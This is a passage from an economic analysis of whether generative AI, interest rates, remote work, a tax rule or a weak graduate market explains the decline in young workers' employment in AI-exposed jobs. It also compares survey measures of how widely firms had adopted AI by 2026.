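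Iscenko and Curto Millet take the larger fall in exposed postings in early 2020 as a sign that exposed occupations react strongly to any downturn. But in the payroll records, hiring fell less and separations fell more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones during the pandemic. The pandemic slump, which closed restaurants, is also weak evidence of how exposed occupations would react to a slump caused by expensive credit.

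Interest rates probably caused some of the decline in 2022 and 2023. That would fit the payroll study's finding that, once shocks to whole firms are removed, the decline becomes significant only in 2024.

### The pandemic hiring boom

Demand for software and online services jumped in 2020 and 2021, and technology companies hired more people to meet it. If they hired more than they needed, they would later have cut back even without AI. Frank and colleagues consider the fall in software-developer job postings from early 2022 more consistent with such a correction than with automation.

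The simplest test is to leave out the technology sector and see how much of the decline remains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this in two ways, using the firms that ADP has served since 2021. The figures are changes in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026, in points relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Sample | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
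|---|---|---|
| All firms and occupations | −16.4 | −19.3 |
| Without computer occupations | −16.4 | −19.0 |
| Without technology firms | −14.7 | −16.6 |

Dropping programmers and other computer occupations barely changes the results, while dropping information and computer-services firms removes about a seventh of the fall in the most exposed fifth. The paper doesn't report a version that drops both, which would be a stricter test because the first sample still includes recruiters at software companies and the second still includes programmers at banks.

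The technology sector is also too small to explain a decline across all office work. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that high-tech industries employ about 5.6% of American workers and about 10% of those with a degree. The fifth of occupations most exposed to AI also includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and loan officers.

The pandemic boom matters more for the unemployment claims, because claims in 2023–25 were well above their 2015–19 level only in computer and mathematical jobs. A correction in technology could therefore account for much of what is unusual in the claims data. Outside technology, the boom could explain the decline only if over-hiring had been widespread. The rise in exposed jobs' relative employment up to mid-2020 does not by itself show this, because it came at least partly from lockdown job losses in unexposed jobs.

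### The tax rule on research costs

Until 2022, American companies could deduct their research spending from their taxable profit in the same year. Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, and the law counts software development as research. Congress had passed the change in 2017 with a delayed start.

Suppose a company takes in $5 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule it would have no taxable profit. Under the new one it could deduct only a tenth of the spending in the first year, because the five-year deduction period began at the middle of the tax year. It would owe 21% tax on $4.5 million, or $945,000, despite making no profit. If its spending stayed the same, its deductions would grow each year and match its spending by the sixth. The company would get the deductions eventually, but it would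 need cash for the tax in the meantime, and a small software company might find that cash by not hiring.

The tax rule took effect just as postings for developers peaked, so the timing fits, but Frank and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard it as evidence against this explanation that their results hold without technology firms and computer occupations. That seems right for the decline as a whole, because the rule gives firms no reason to hire fewer receptionists unless it leaves them short of cash. It remains a plausible contributor to the decline among programmers, though nobody has measured its effect. But it raises the cost of developers in proportion to their pay, so it doesn't explain why young workers lost the most. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research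 in July 2025.

### Remote work

A beginner costs a firm some of its experienced workers' time and repays it later by becoming experienced. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes this a worse bargain, since people who aren't in the same room take longer to supervise and learn more slowly. In their model, the value to a firm of employing one more junior worker is

$$V_J = \frac{p + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

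Here $p$ is what the junior adds each year minus their pay and the senior time they use, $\lambda$ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, $V_S$ is the value of a senior, $r$ is the interest rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which juniors leave.

With the invented values $V_S$ = $100,000, $p$ = $5,000, $\lambda$ = 0.3, $r$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0.25, a junior is worth about $58,000 to the firm. If remote work slows learning so that $\lambda$ falls to 0.2, and extra supervision reduces $p$ to zero, the value falls to $40,000. In the model, firms hire in proportion to these values. If recruiting costs are the same for both groups and the value of a senior doesn't change, the junior share of new hires drops from 37% to 29%.

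The same equation would describe AI if chatbots did the tasks beginners used to do ($p$ falls) or learn from ($\lambda$ falls). So the mechanism is plausible, but only data can show which cause was at work.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) compares occupations that can be done remotely with those that can't. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The rise came from occupations that can be done remotely, where young graduates' unemployment went up by almost 1 percentage point. In other occupations, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to older workers' in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The economists calculate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise for all young graduates.

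That figure is a rough calculation that seems to count the whole difference between remotable and other occupations as an effect of remote work, although the remotable ones differ in other ways. The economists do find that the difference remains when they hold AI exposure constant. The gap also opened with the pandemic, which supports their case.

More direct evidence comes from one Fortune 500 company. While its offices were closed, it hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers, except on teams spread over several locations. An economy-wide slump would be unlikely to cause this difference between teams. But this is a single firm, and one reader of the post pointed out that the evidence on mentoring comes from software engineers, whose work may differ from most office work.

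Lambert and Schindler put remote work and AI exposure into one regression as explanations for the early decline. They measured remote work by the share of an occupation's 2021–22 job adverts that offered at least one day a week at home. Across 683 occupations, this share had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom.

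Two causes that overlap this much are easy to confuse. If a researcher includes only AI exposure, its coefficient also picks up part of the effect of remote work:

$$\beta_{\text{AI alone}} = \beta_{\text{AI}} + \rho\,\beta_{\text{remote}}$$

where $\rho$ is how much remote exposure rises, on average, with one more unit of AI exposure. When Lambert and Schindler entered each measure on its own, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a fall of 1.34 points in the junior share of new hires after 2022, and one more of remote exposure with a fall of 1.69. When they entered them together, the AI figure shrank to 0.41 and the remote figure only to 1.42. A value of 0.65 for $\rho$ fits these numbers, since −0.41 − 0.65 × 1.42 is about −1.33.

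This result held up when they dropped each major occupational group in turn, and in almost every combination of country and method. In the United Kingdom, AI exposure and remote work both remained significant for new hires in one of the two versions. By the authors' calculation, an unmeasured characteristic could remove the effect of remote work if it explained 4–8% of the remaining variation in both remote exposure and hiring. For the effect of AI, 0.4–2% would be enough.

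They also compared firms that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 with firms whose mix of occupations was similarly suited to remote work and to AI. The junior share of hires and the share of adverts asking for little experience each fell by roughly 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that offered remote work. Their data had no equivalent measure of AI adoption, so they couldn't run the same test for AI.

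Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on their payroll records and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for each standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Study | AI, alone | AI, with remote work | Remote work, alone | Remote work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, from 2023 | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
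| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 against 2019 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The two studies define junior hires differently, so their samples need not be the only reason they disagree. The payroll team note this difference, though elsewhere they say the samples must explain the disagreement because the specifications are identical. They classify hires as junior by age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority level that the data firm Revelio Labs infers from job titles and work histories. A 24-year-old who joins as an associate is junior in the payroll study but not in Lambert and Schindler's. If firms kept hiring people in their twenties but expected them to have more experience, the two measures would diverge.

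The payroll result also has a weakness, because AI exposure already had a statistically significant coefficient of −0.59 in 2018 when both measures are in the model. Only about two thirds of the 2025 figure therefore goes beyond the pre-pandemic level.

Controlling for remote work also changes the main payroll estimate little. The 17.9-point fall in young employment becomes 15.2 points with Lambert and Schindler's measure, and 17.3 with a simpler classification of which jobs people could do from home. Young workers lost ground even in exposed occupations that can't be done remotely, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks.

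The explanation for the early decline depends on the data source. Online profiles point to remote work, payrolls point to AI, and British job adverts showed no relative decline from AI exposure once Henseke and colleagues allowed for remote work. Payrolls are the better record of who has a job, but they cover only one company's clients, while the profiles and adverts cover four countries.

The timing gives only limited support to remote work as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler put the downward break in the junior share in late 2022, more than two years after offices closed, so an explanation based on remote work needs a delay, just as one based on AI does. (The newsletter Forked Lightning, using the same chart, dates the start of the decline to early 2022.) Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms adjusted their hiring only when emergency arrangements became permanent. That could be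 true, but the Fortune 500 company changed its hiring while its offices were still closed.

Remote work and AI may also be connected. David Deming, who writes Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work made it easier to hand tasks to a chatbot, a regression estimate of how much remote work contributed to the decline will include some of AI's effect.

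### Education

The control that matters most in the payroll study is the share of an occupation's workers who had a degree in 2017. Adding it cuts the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth about in half:

| Controls | Firms served since 2018 | Firms served since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| Degree share, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

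Even the estimate of −9.1 is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −19.5 to +1.3, so the data are consistent with both no effect of AI exposure and the full original estimate.

The early decline may reflect a weaker market for all new graduates rather than AI. Schooling during the pandemic may have left graduates less prepared, or there may have been too many of them for the jobs available. Because graduates go into exposed occupations, those occupations would then lose young workers even without AI. Frank and colleagues favour this interpretation, and their evidence fits it, because even before ChatGPT was released, the class of 2021 was getting fewer exposed jobs than earlier classes. Tucker also lists rising education levels in exposed occupations as a possible cause of the changes that began around 2020. If people study for longer before entering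 these occupations, fewer of them will be working at 23, even if firms want to hire just as many.

The other reading is that the degree share is another measure of what AI can do. If AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, the degree share may measure an occupation's dependence on that knowledge better than a score built from task descriptions. Controlling for it would then remove part of AI's effect, even though the share dates from 2017 and AI can't have changed it.

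A regression can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak graduate market. Suppose AI reduces hiring in proportion to how much an occupation relies on taught knowledge, and the exposure score and the degree share measure this reliance equally well but imperfectly. A regression with both would attribute about half of the effect to each. The result could look the same if AI caused half of the decline and a weak graduate market caused the other half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control for degree share as the two ends of a range.

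The regression also has no graduate jobs with very low exposure to compare with the exposed ones, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a degree share above 35%.

In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers has declined overall, and AI exposure makes little difference, as would be expected in a weak graduate market. In occupations where at most 30% have degrees, employment of young workers has grown in the least exposed occupations and fallen in the most exposed, and workers up to age 30 show a similar split. A weak graduate market can't easily explain that, but older office software might, since it has been replacing some clerical work for decades.

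Frank and colleagues tested whether AI has made taught knowledge less valuable. They compared the learning objectives in 3 million university syllabi with the tasks that language models can speed up, and matched the results to about 1.26 million graduates. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found their first jobs sooner and earned more than other graduates, though the differences were very small. If AI had devalued this knowledge, they should have done worse. However, the syllabi end in 2017. Students also choose their courses, so those who took more technical programmes may have been stronger candidates anyway.

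One result in the same analysis points the other way. Before the launch, one standard deviation more AI exposure in a graduate's first job went with a salary 0.089 standard deviations higher. Afterwards the difference was 0.027, about 70% smaller. However, Revelio estimates these salaries with a model, and the payroll records show no clear link between exposure and young hires' starting pay.

### Predictions for a gap that is still widening

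Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and have since come down, while the shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs has kept growing. This is evidence against interest rates as the main cause, but it is weaker than it seems.

A hiring boom lowers employment in the 22-to-25 group four years later, when the many people hired at 22 turn 26. If people are hired only at 22, those who turned 26 between mid-2025 and mid-2026 were hired between mid-2021 and mid-2022, when postings in exposed occupations were at their peak. The end of the pandemic boom could therefore explain some of the latest widening.

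It can't explain how far the group's employment has fallen. Relative employment in the most exposed jobs ended up about 17 points below its 2018–19 level, so firms must have hired well below normal for several years.

From the second half of 2026, the people leaving the group are those who joined after hiring slowed. These intakes were already small, so the explanations now predict different paths:

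| Cause | When it began | Likely path of the gap from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | March 2022 | Narrows as hiring recovers |
| End of the hiring boom | Early 2022 | Returns to its level of 2018–19 |
| Tax rule on research costs | January 2022, until 2025 | Narrows, mainly among programmers |
| Remote work | 2020 | Levels off, and narrows where staff return to offices |
| Weaker preparation of graduates | 2020–21 | Persists for years, mainly in graduate jobs |
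| AI | 2023 or later | Keeps widening as tools improve and more firms use them |

Remote work, weaker preparation and AI could each explain a gap that outlasts high interest rates. If firms made a single lasting cut in hiring, whatever the cause, the gap should stop widening once the smaller intakes have replaced the earlier, larger ones, by about 2027. Of the causes in the table, only AI gives a clear reason for the gap to keep growing after that. The payroll team update their figures every month, so it will soon be possible to check whether it does.

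## How fast did firms adopt generative AI, and was it fast enough?

If AI caused the gap, which is still widening, enough firms must have adopted it early enough to open the gap. In September 2023, when young workers in exposed jobs had already been losing ground for months, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By November 2026 the figure was 25%, though the Bureau had changed its question twice since September 2023. Other surveys from late 2025 give figures up to four times as high as the Bureau's for the same period. The surveys measure different things, and the case for or against AI as a cause depends heavily on which one is used.

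### The Census Bureau's curve

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million American employers outside farming. The Bureau surveys them in six panels of 200,000, one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the survey every twelve weeks. From September 2023 the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and gave examples such as machine learning and virtual agents.

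On that wording, adoption grew slowly at first. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), by Bureau researchers, reports a rise from 3.7% to 5.4% by February 2024. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives 10% for September 2025. Most of that rise came in the year to September 2025, when the rate grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. That growth implies a rate of about 5.7% a year earlier.

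In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the series and found that growth steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around late August 2024. That date is too uncertain to tie to Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that young people's job starts fell in 2024. Poleg calls the break exploratory, and a break search would pick out some date even if growth had been smooth.

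In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists every figure from the Bureau's releases since then.

| Date (end of the two weeks, where known) | Firms using AI | What the Bureau asked about |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | AI in producing goods or services |
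| February 2024 | 5.4% | AI in producing goods or services |
| September 2025 | about 10% | AI in producing goods or services |
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | AI in any business function |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5% | AI in any business function |
| 17 May 2026 | 20.6% | AI in any business function |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | AI in any business function |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | "Super Intelligence" in any business function |

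In the last change, the Bureau followed an executive order and replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026, with a note that the older name was AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question also gives more examples of office work, such as marketing and coding. Neither change seems to have affected the results much, since the first two with this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

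Firms' measured use of AI nearly doubled in a few weeks because the survey question changed in November 2025. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the jump came from firms that use AI in marketing, administration or finance, which the older question had missed.

Multiplying the older figures by about 1.7 doesn't work as a way to join the two series, because the multiplier varies too much. Allen reports that the rate in professional services rose by 47% between the old and new wording, from about 23% to 33% of firms, while the rate in manufacturing rose by 159%, from about 5% to 12%. The national multiplier would therefore have been too high for professional services and too low for manufacturing. The multiplier could easily have been different in 2023 too, when more of the users were new to chatbots.

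European data suggest a much larger multiplier. The European Union's survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. About a fifth of the European firms that use AI use it in production, so the share using it for any purpose is about five times as large. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this relationship to the 7% of American firms using AI in production in early 2025 and got 34%. When the new American question was introduced, the share was 17%. The economists attribute some of the difference to the European list, because a firm that sees speech recognition named may remember that it uses it.

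### From 18% to 78%

At the end of 2025, several estimates of American adoption were in circulation:

| Estimate | Who answered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms, to the Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| 32% | The same firms | Workers employed at those firms |
| 41% | Individuals, in the Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
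| 54% | Executives, in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers employed at firms that use language models |
| 78% | The same executives | Workers employed at firms that use any kind of AI |

The first two differ only in weighting. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. According to Willison's chart, an average of 40.7% of these large firms used AI in the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, against 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. Weighting each size group by its share of employment gives an adoption rate of about 34% for these surveys, compared with about 23% when every firm counts equally. The weighted figure is probably still too low, because the largest firms in the top group use AI more than the others in it.

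The executives answered a broader question. They chose the technologies their firm currently used from a list that included language models, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A factory with robots and no chatbot would count towards the 78%. The figure for language models is 54%, which is more relevant to office jobs.

Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten firms told the Census Bureau they didn't know whether they used AI. Executives probably know more, but Allen suggests they may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, they may have felt pressure not to report it, because companies worried about security.

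*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses special questions that the Census Bureau added to its business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. It found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work themselves. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses it, which is hard to believe. The survey of individuals includes government staff and others whom the business survey leaves out, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Firms' representatives probably don't know about much of their colleagues' use.

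The highest estimates of adoption by firms come from payments data. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That share jumped after ChatGPT's launch and has risen steadily since. The September figure is over twice the Census rate for the same month, so the firms in the payments data may be more inclined than most to buy software.

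For a study of jobs, an adoption rate weighted by employment is usually the right one, because one insurer with 50,000 staff can affect more jobs than thousands of small shops. But the highest weighted figure isn't necessarily the best, because it can include workers whose own departments don't use AI. If a bank uses AI only in its fraud department, its tellers still count as working at an adopting firm.

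### What executives report in four countries

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The 78% comes from the American answers. Central banks ran the surveys in every country except Australia, which helped recruit executives who answered without payment and whose identities staff could check.

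| Country | Use any AI | Report no effect on jobs in the past three years | Average effect on jobs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | +0.07% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | +0.32% |

The British figure had risen from 61% in early 2025, so the surveys may disagree partly because they were taken a few months apart.

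The averages in the last column are approximate. Executives chose one of five answers, ranging from a rise in employment of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%, and Yotzov and colleagues counted each large effect as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the payroll study if AI caused the whole shortfall among young workers. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs was about 15% in July 2025. Without that gap, and with other jobs unchanged, ADP's sample would have had roughly 9% more workers aged 22 to 25. That age group makes up about 7% of the sample, so the missing jobs would amount to about 0.65% of all employment. American executives reported a loss about a seventh as large.

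But an executive whose firm had 0.65% fewer staff because of AI, about two jobs in a firm of 300, might well answer "no impact". The firm may also have hired two experienced people instead of two beginners, and then "no impact" on total employment would be correct.

Executives expect larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7%. The predicted cuts are larger in the United Kingdom (1.4%) and the United States (1.2%) and smaller in Germany, while Australian executives are evenly split between expecting gains and losses. In a follow-up question, some of the British firms that expected cuts attributed about two thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people rather than to more departures. American workers, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% on average.

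### How deeply firms use it

Adoption rates count a firm that drafts newsletters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around one. The Census Bureau's special questions help distinguish between such firms. The sample included about 117,000 businesses, though only about 10% of those asked replied.

Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the Bureau listed. Sales and marketing was the most common (52%), ahead of strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two thirds of the firms that described an effect on tasks said AI only helped with work that employees already did. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports from the same data that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI. About 15% had trained existing staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired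 anyone with AI skills.

The Bureau also asked how AI had affected the business's total employment in the last six months. It had asked the same thing two years earlier:

| AI-using firms reporting that AI had | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Not changed employment | 94.6% | 95.7% |

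Firms of different sizes gave similar answers, and weighting by employment made little difference. Information was the only sector where fewer than 92% reported no change.

The shares in the table are stable, but many more firms used AI in the second period, so 2.0% of users is more firms than 2.6% was in the first. The two groups of users also differ, because the broader wording brought in lighter users, who would be less likely to cut jobs.

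Replacement of tasks has also increased, though from a very low level. The Bureau's researchers found in early 2024 that about 27% of AI-using firms had replaced some worker tasks, according to an abstract quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy*. Two years later, when many more firms used AI, 10% of AI-using firms said it performed a task that an employee used to do. As a share of all firms, that is a rise from about 1.4% to 1.8%. Among firms that had replaced tasks, the share that had replaced "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, or from roughly one in 3,000 of all American firms to one in 800. Differences in wording make these comparisons rough.

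Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they had spread AI across more functions or had spent more on changing their operations for it. Once they controlled for these two factors, wider use by workers in their own tasks had no significant link with cuts. This fits the idea that firms cut jobs when they reorganise work, rather than when employees merely use a chatbot. The causation could also run the other way, since a firm that has already decided to shrink has a reason to invest in tools that let it do more with fewer people.

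Workers report a similar pattern. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share using generative AI for their job rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), written by economists who run that survey, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. In November 2025, only 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week. Executives in the four-country survey used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

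Spending is growing faster than use. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and planned to spend about half as much again, $2,068, in 2026. This suggests that the shallow use of 2025 may not last, though spending in 2026 can't help explain a decline in 2023.

### Plans and what followed

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within the next six months. Comparing their answers with later use shows how well firms predict their own adoption.

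| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months | Actual use about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| Autumn 2025 | about 14% | no comparable figure |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 20.6% to 21.8% |
| Early May 2026 | at most 23% | 25.0%, on the "Super Intelligence" wording |

The 14% comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). It is the last figure for planned use under the U.S. Census Bureau's old question wording, which the Bureau changed before anyone could check the figure. The 23% is the top of the range for the months up to May 2026 in the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

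Firms as a group were a little too optimistic about their AI use in 2024 and then roughly right, and by late 2026 use had exceeded their plans. That is a good forecasting record for such a new technology, but the totals can match even if many individual firms changed their minds in both directions.

Their predictions about jobs were much worse. In early 2024, about 12% of AI-using firms expected AI to change their employment in the near future. Two years later, only 4.3% said it had done so in the past six months. This is a reason to be cautious about the 1.2% cut that American executives now expect, and about the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that a third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year. Yotzov and colleagues show that their executives accurately forecast their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But executives make those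 forecasts regularly and can learn from their mistakes, while nobody has had much practice at predicting the effect of language models.

### Did the decline come too early?

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that firms weren't using AI widely enough in 2023 to have caused the fall in young people's employment. They looked at software engineers and customer service workers, the two occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used as examples. Almost half of the total decline in these jobs had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Yet they note that in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10% planned to within six months. The models were also unreliable, so cautious companies are unlikely to have based mass hiring decisions on them.

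A little arithmetic makes this objection sharper. Suppose firms that use AI employ a share $a$ of the workers in question, and that other firms change nothing. If employment across all firms falls by $d$, the firms that use AI must have cut by

$$c = \frac{d}{a}$$

If adopters employ a fifth of the workers and total employment falls by 5%, for example, adopters must have cut by 25%.

For late 2023, $d$ has to be a guess. The 2025 version of the payroll study estimated the fall among young workers in exposed jobs at 16%. If about half of that fall had happened by mid-2023, as in the two example occupations, $d$ was about 8%. The table shows the cuts this value of $d$ would require.

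| Measure of adoption | $a$ | Required cut, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms using AI, late 2023 | under 6% | over 133% |
| All firms, weighted by employment, February 2024 | 9% | 89% |
| Large firms using AI or planning to, late 2023 | under 10% | over 80% |

A firm can't cut more than 100% of its young staff, so the first row is impossible. The other two would need almost every adopter to empty its junior ranks within months. (The third row also assumes that firms with plans cut as deeply as firms that already used AI.)

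The limit is tighter if firms shrank only by hiring fewer people, because even a complete freeze removes only about a quarter of this age group in a year, plus those who quit. If about half had gone by then, an 8% fall would require firms employing 16% of the workers to have frozen junior hiring completely.

On these numbers, AI didn't cause most of the early decline. If adopters had employed 9% of young workers in exposed jobs and cut their number by a drastic 20%, total young employment in those jobs would have fallen by 1.8%.

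Defenders of the AI explanation have several replies. All of them amount to saying that the true $a$ was larger.

The narrow question is the best of them. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated the employment-weighted rate at 11% on the old wording in November 2025. On the new wording, it was 32% over the following months, 2.9 times as high. If the same multiplier applied in early 2024, adopters employed about 26% of workers instead of 9%, and the required cut falls from 89% to about 31%.

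That is possible, though still very large for tools that most firms had only just begun to try. The firms that the broader question adds also weaken the reply somewhat, because they use AI for things like marketing copy and are the least likely to have stopped hiring because of it.

Employees' unofficial use also raises $a$. Allen cites early workplace surveys that found a fair amount of use without management's knowledge or approval. The earliest figure from the Real-Time Population Survey is 33% of workers in August 2024. Even if use had been that high a year earlier, which it almost certainly wasn't, the required cut would be 24%.

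It's less clear how unofficial use would reduce hiring. A manager who doesn't know that the team uses ChatGPT can't decide to replace a junior post with it, but might still leave a vacancy unfilled because the team is coping without a new hire. Such a firm would truthfully report no AI use and no effect on jobs, so the surveys couldn't detect this. But workers take time to learn to use AI. The St. Louis Fed economists found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and in mid-2023 hardly anyone had that much experience.

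Concentration in exposed sectors helps as well, though less than one might expect. In spring 2026 the adoption rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, against 19.8% for all firms and about 14% in retail. If firms in information, finance and professional services, which employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, adopt at twice the national rate and the rest at nine tenths of it, the adoption rate facing exposed workers is

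$$0.38 \times 2 + 0.62 \times 0.9 \approx 1.3$$

times the national one. Combined with the multiplier for the broader question, this raises $a$ to about 34% and lowers the required cut to about 23%.

AI use is far more concentrated in some occupations. In the year to May 2026, about 80% or more of computer programmers used AI at work. The objection is therefore weakest for programmers, who could also use Copilot before ChatGPT came out. It is strongest for jobs like reception work, which scores high on exposure although only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI. AI could still have affected receptionists who don't use it, because an automated phone system can take over their work, but their employers would have had to buy and install the system, which takes time.

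The formula also assumes that employment at firms without AI stays the same, which may be wrong. A bank that hands its customer calls to a contractor with chatbots loses jobs without adopting AI itself, and a firm that stops hiring in anticipation of AI doesn't yet count as an adopter. In both cases, $d/a$ would overstate the adopters' cuts. If firms without AI instead hired some of the young people whom adopters turned away, the adopters must have cut by more than $d/a$.

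The objection that firms adopted AI too slowly is therefore strong against the claim that AI caused most of the decline in 2023, but much weaker against the claim that AI had a smaller effect that grew later. The firm-level payroll estimates also suggest this smaller, growing effect. If AI had caused a fall of only 2% by the end of 2023, firms with a quarter of the workers could have produced it with a cut of 8%.

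### The same sum for 2026

By June 2026 the gap had reached 19%, and adoption was widespread enough that timing is no longer the problem. If adopters employ 34% of workers, the employment-weighted estimate for autumn 2026, they would need to have cut young employment in exposed jobs by 56% to produce that gap. Allowing for adopters' concentration in exposed sectors lowers the required cut to about 42%, as does using the worker survey's 45% instead of 34%. With the executives' figure of 78%, it falls to 24%.

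Such cuts are possible over three and a half years, since a firm can make them without dismissing anyone by hiring half as many beginners as before. But they are hard to reconcile with how deeply firms use AI. The 15% of adopters that have built new workflows employ perhaps 5% of all workers, and if only these firms cut back on young staff, $c$ is again far above 100%. Large firms are probably more likely to have built new workflows, so their share of workers may be a few times higher, but even a 15% share would not be enough.

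So either firms have been hiring fewer beginners without reorganising anything, or most of the 19% has other causes. We can't tell which from the surveys, partly because they ask about total employment. A firm that used to hire ten graduates a year, but now hires six and keeps more of its experienced staff, could answer every question on the Census form without revealing the change. The Atlanta Fed's survey is more relevant because it asks executives how they expect AI to affect their hiring of people with and without degrees over the next twelve months.

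## Does hiring fall when a firm adopts AI, or before?

Surveys can't show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring beginners, so economists have to follow individual firms' staff and know which firms adopted AI, and when. Two studies that do this seem to contradict each other. At American firms that advertised for people to build AI into their work, the number of junior staff fell about 9% relative to other firms, while Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots have hired much like the rest. More recent evidence on programmers, from a better research design, shows hiring falling within a year of adoption. It is much less clear whether firms also stopped hiring earlier because they expected AI to do the work.

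### American firms that advertised for AI staff

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger followed 281,111 American firms from 2015 to early 2025, using LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from Revelio Labs. They call a firm an adopter if it posted at least one advert for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. To find these adverts, they searched 199 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and had a language model sort the roughly 600,000 matches. The model classified 131,845 as adverts for integrators and rejected the rest, including one for a customer service job at a company that sells AI software.

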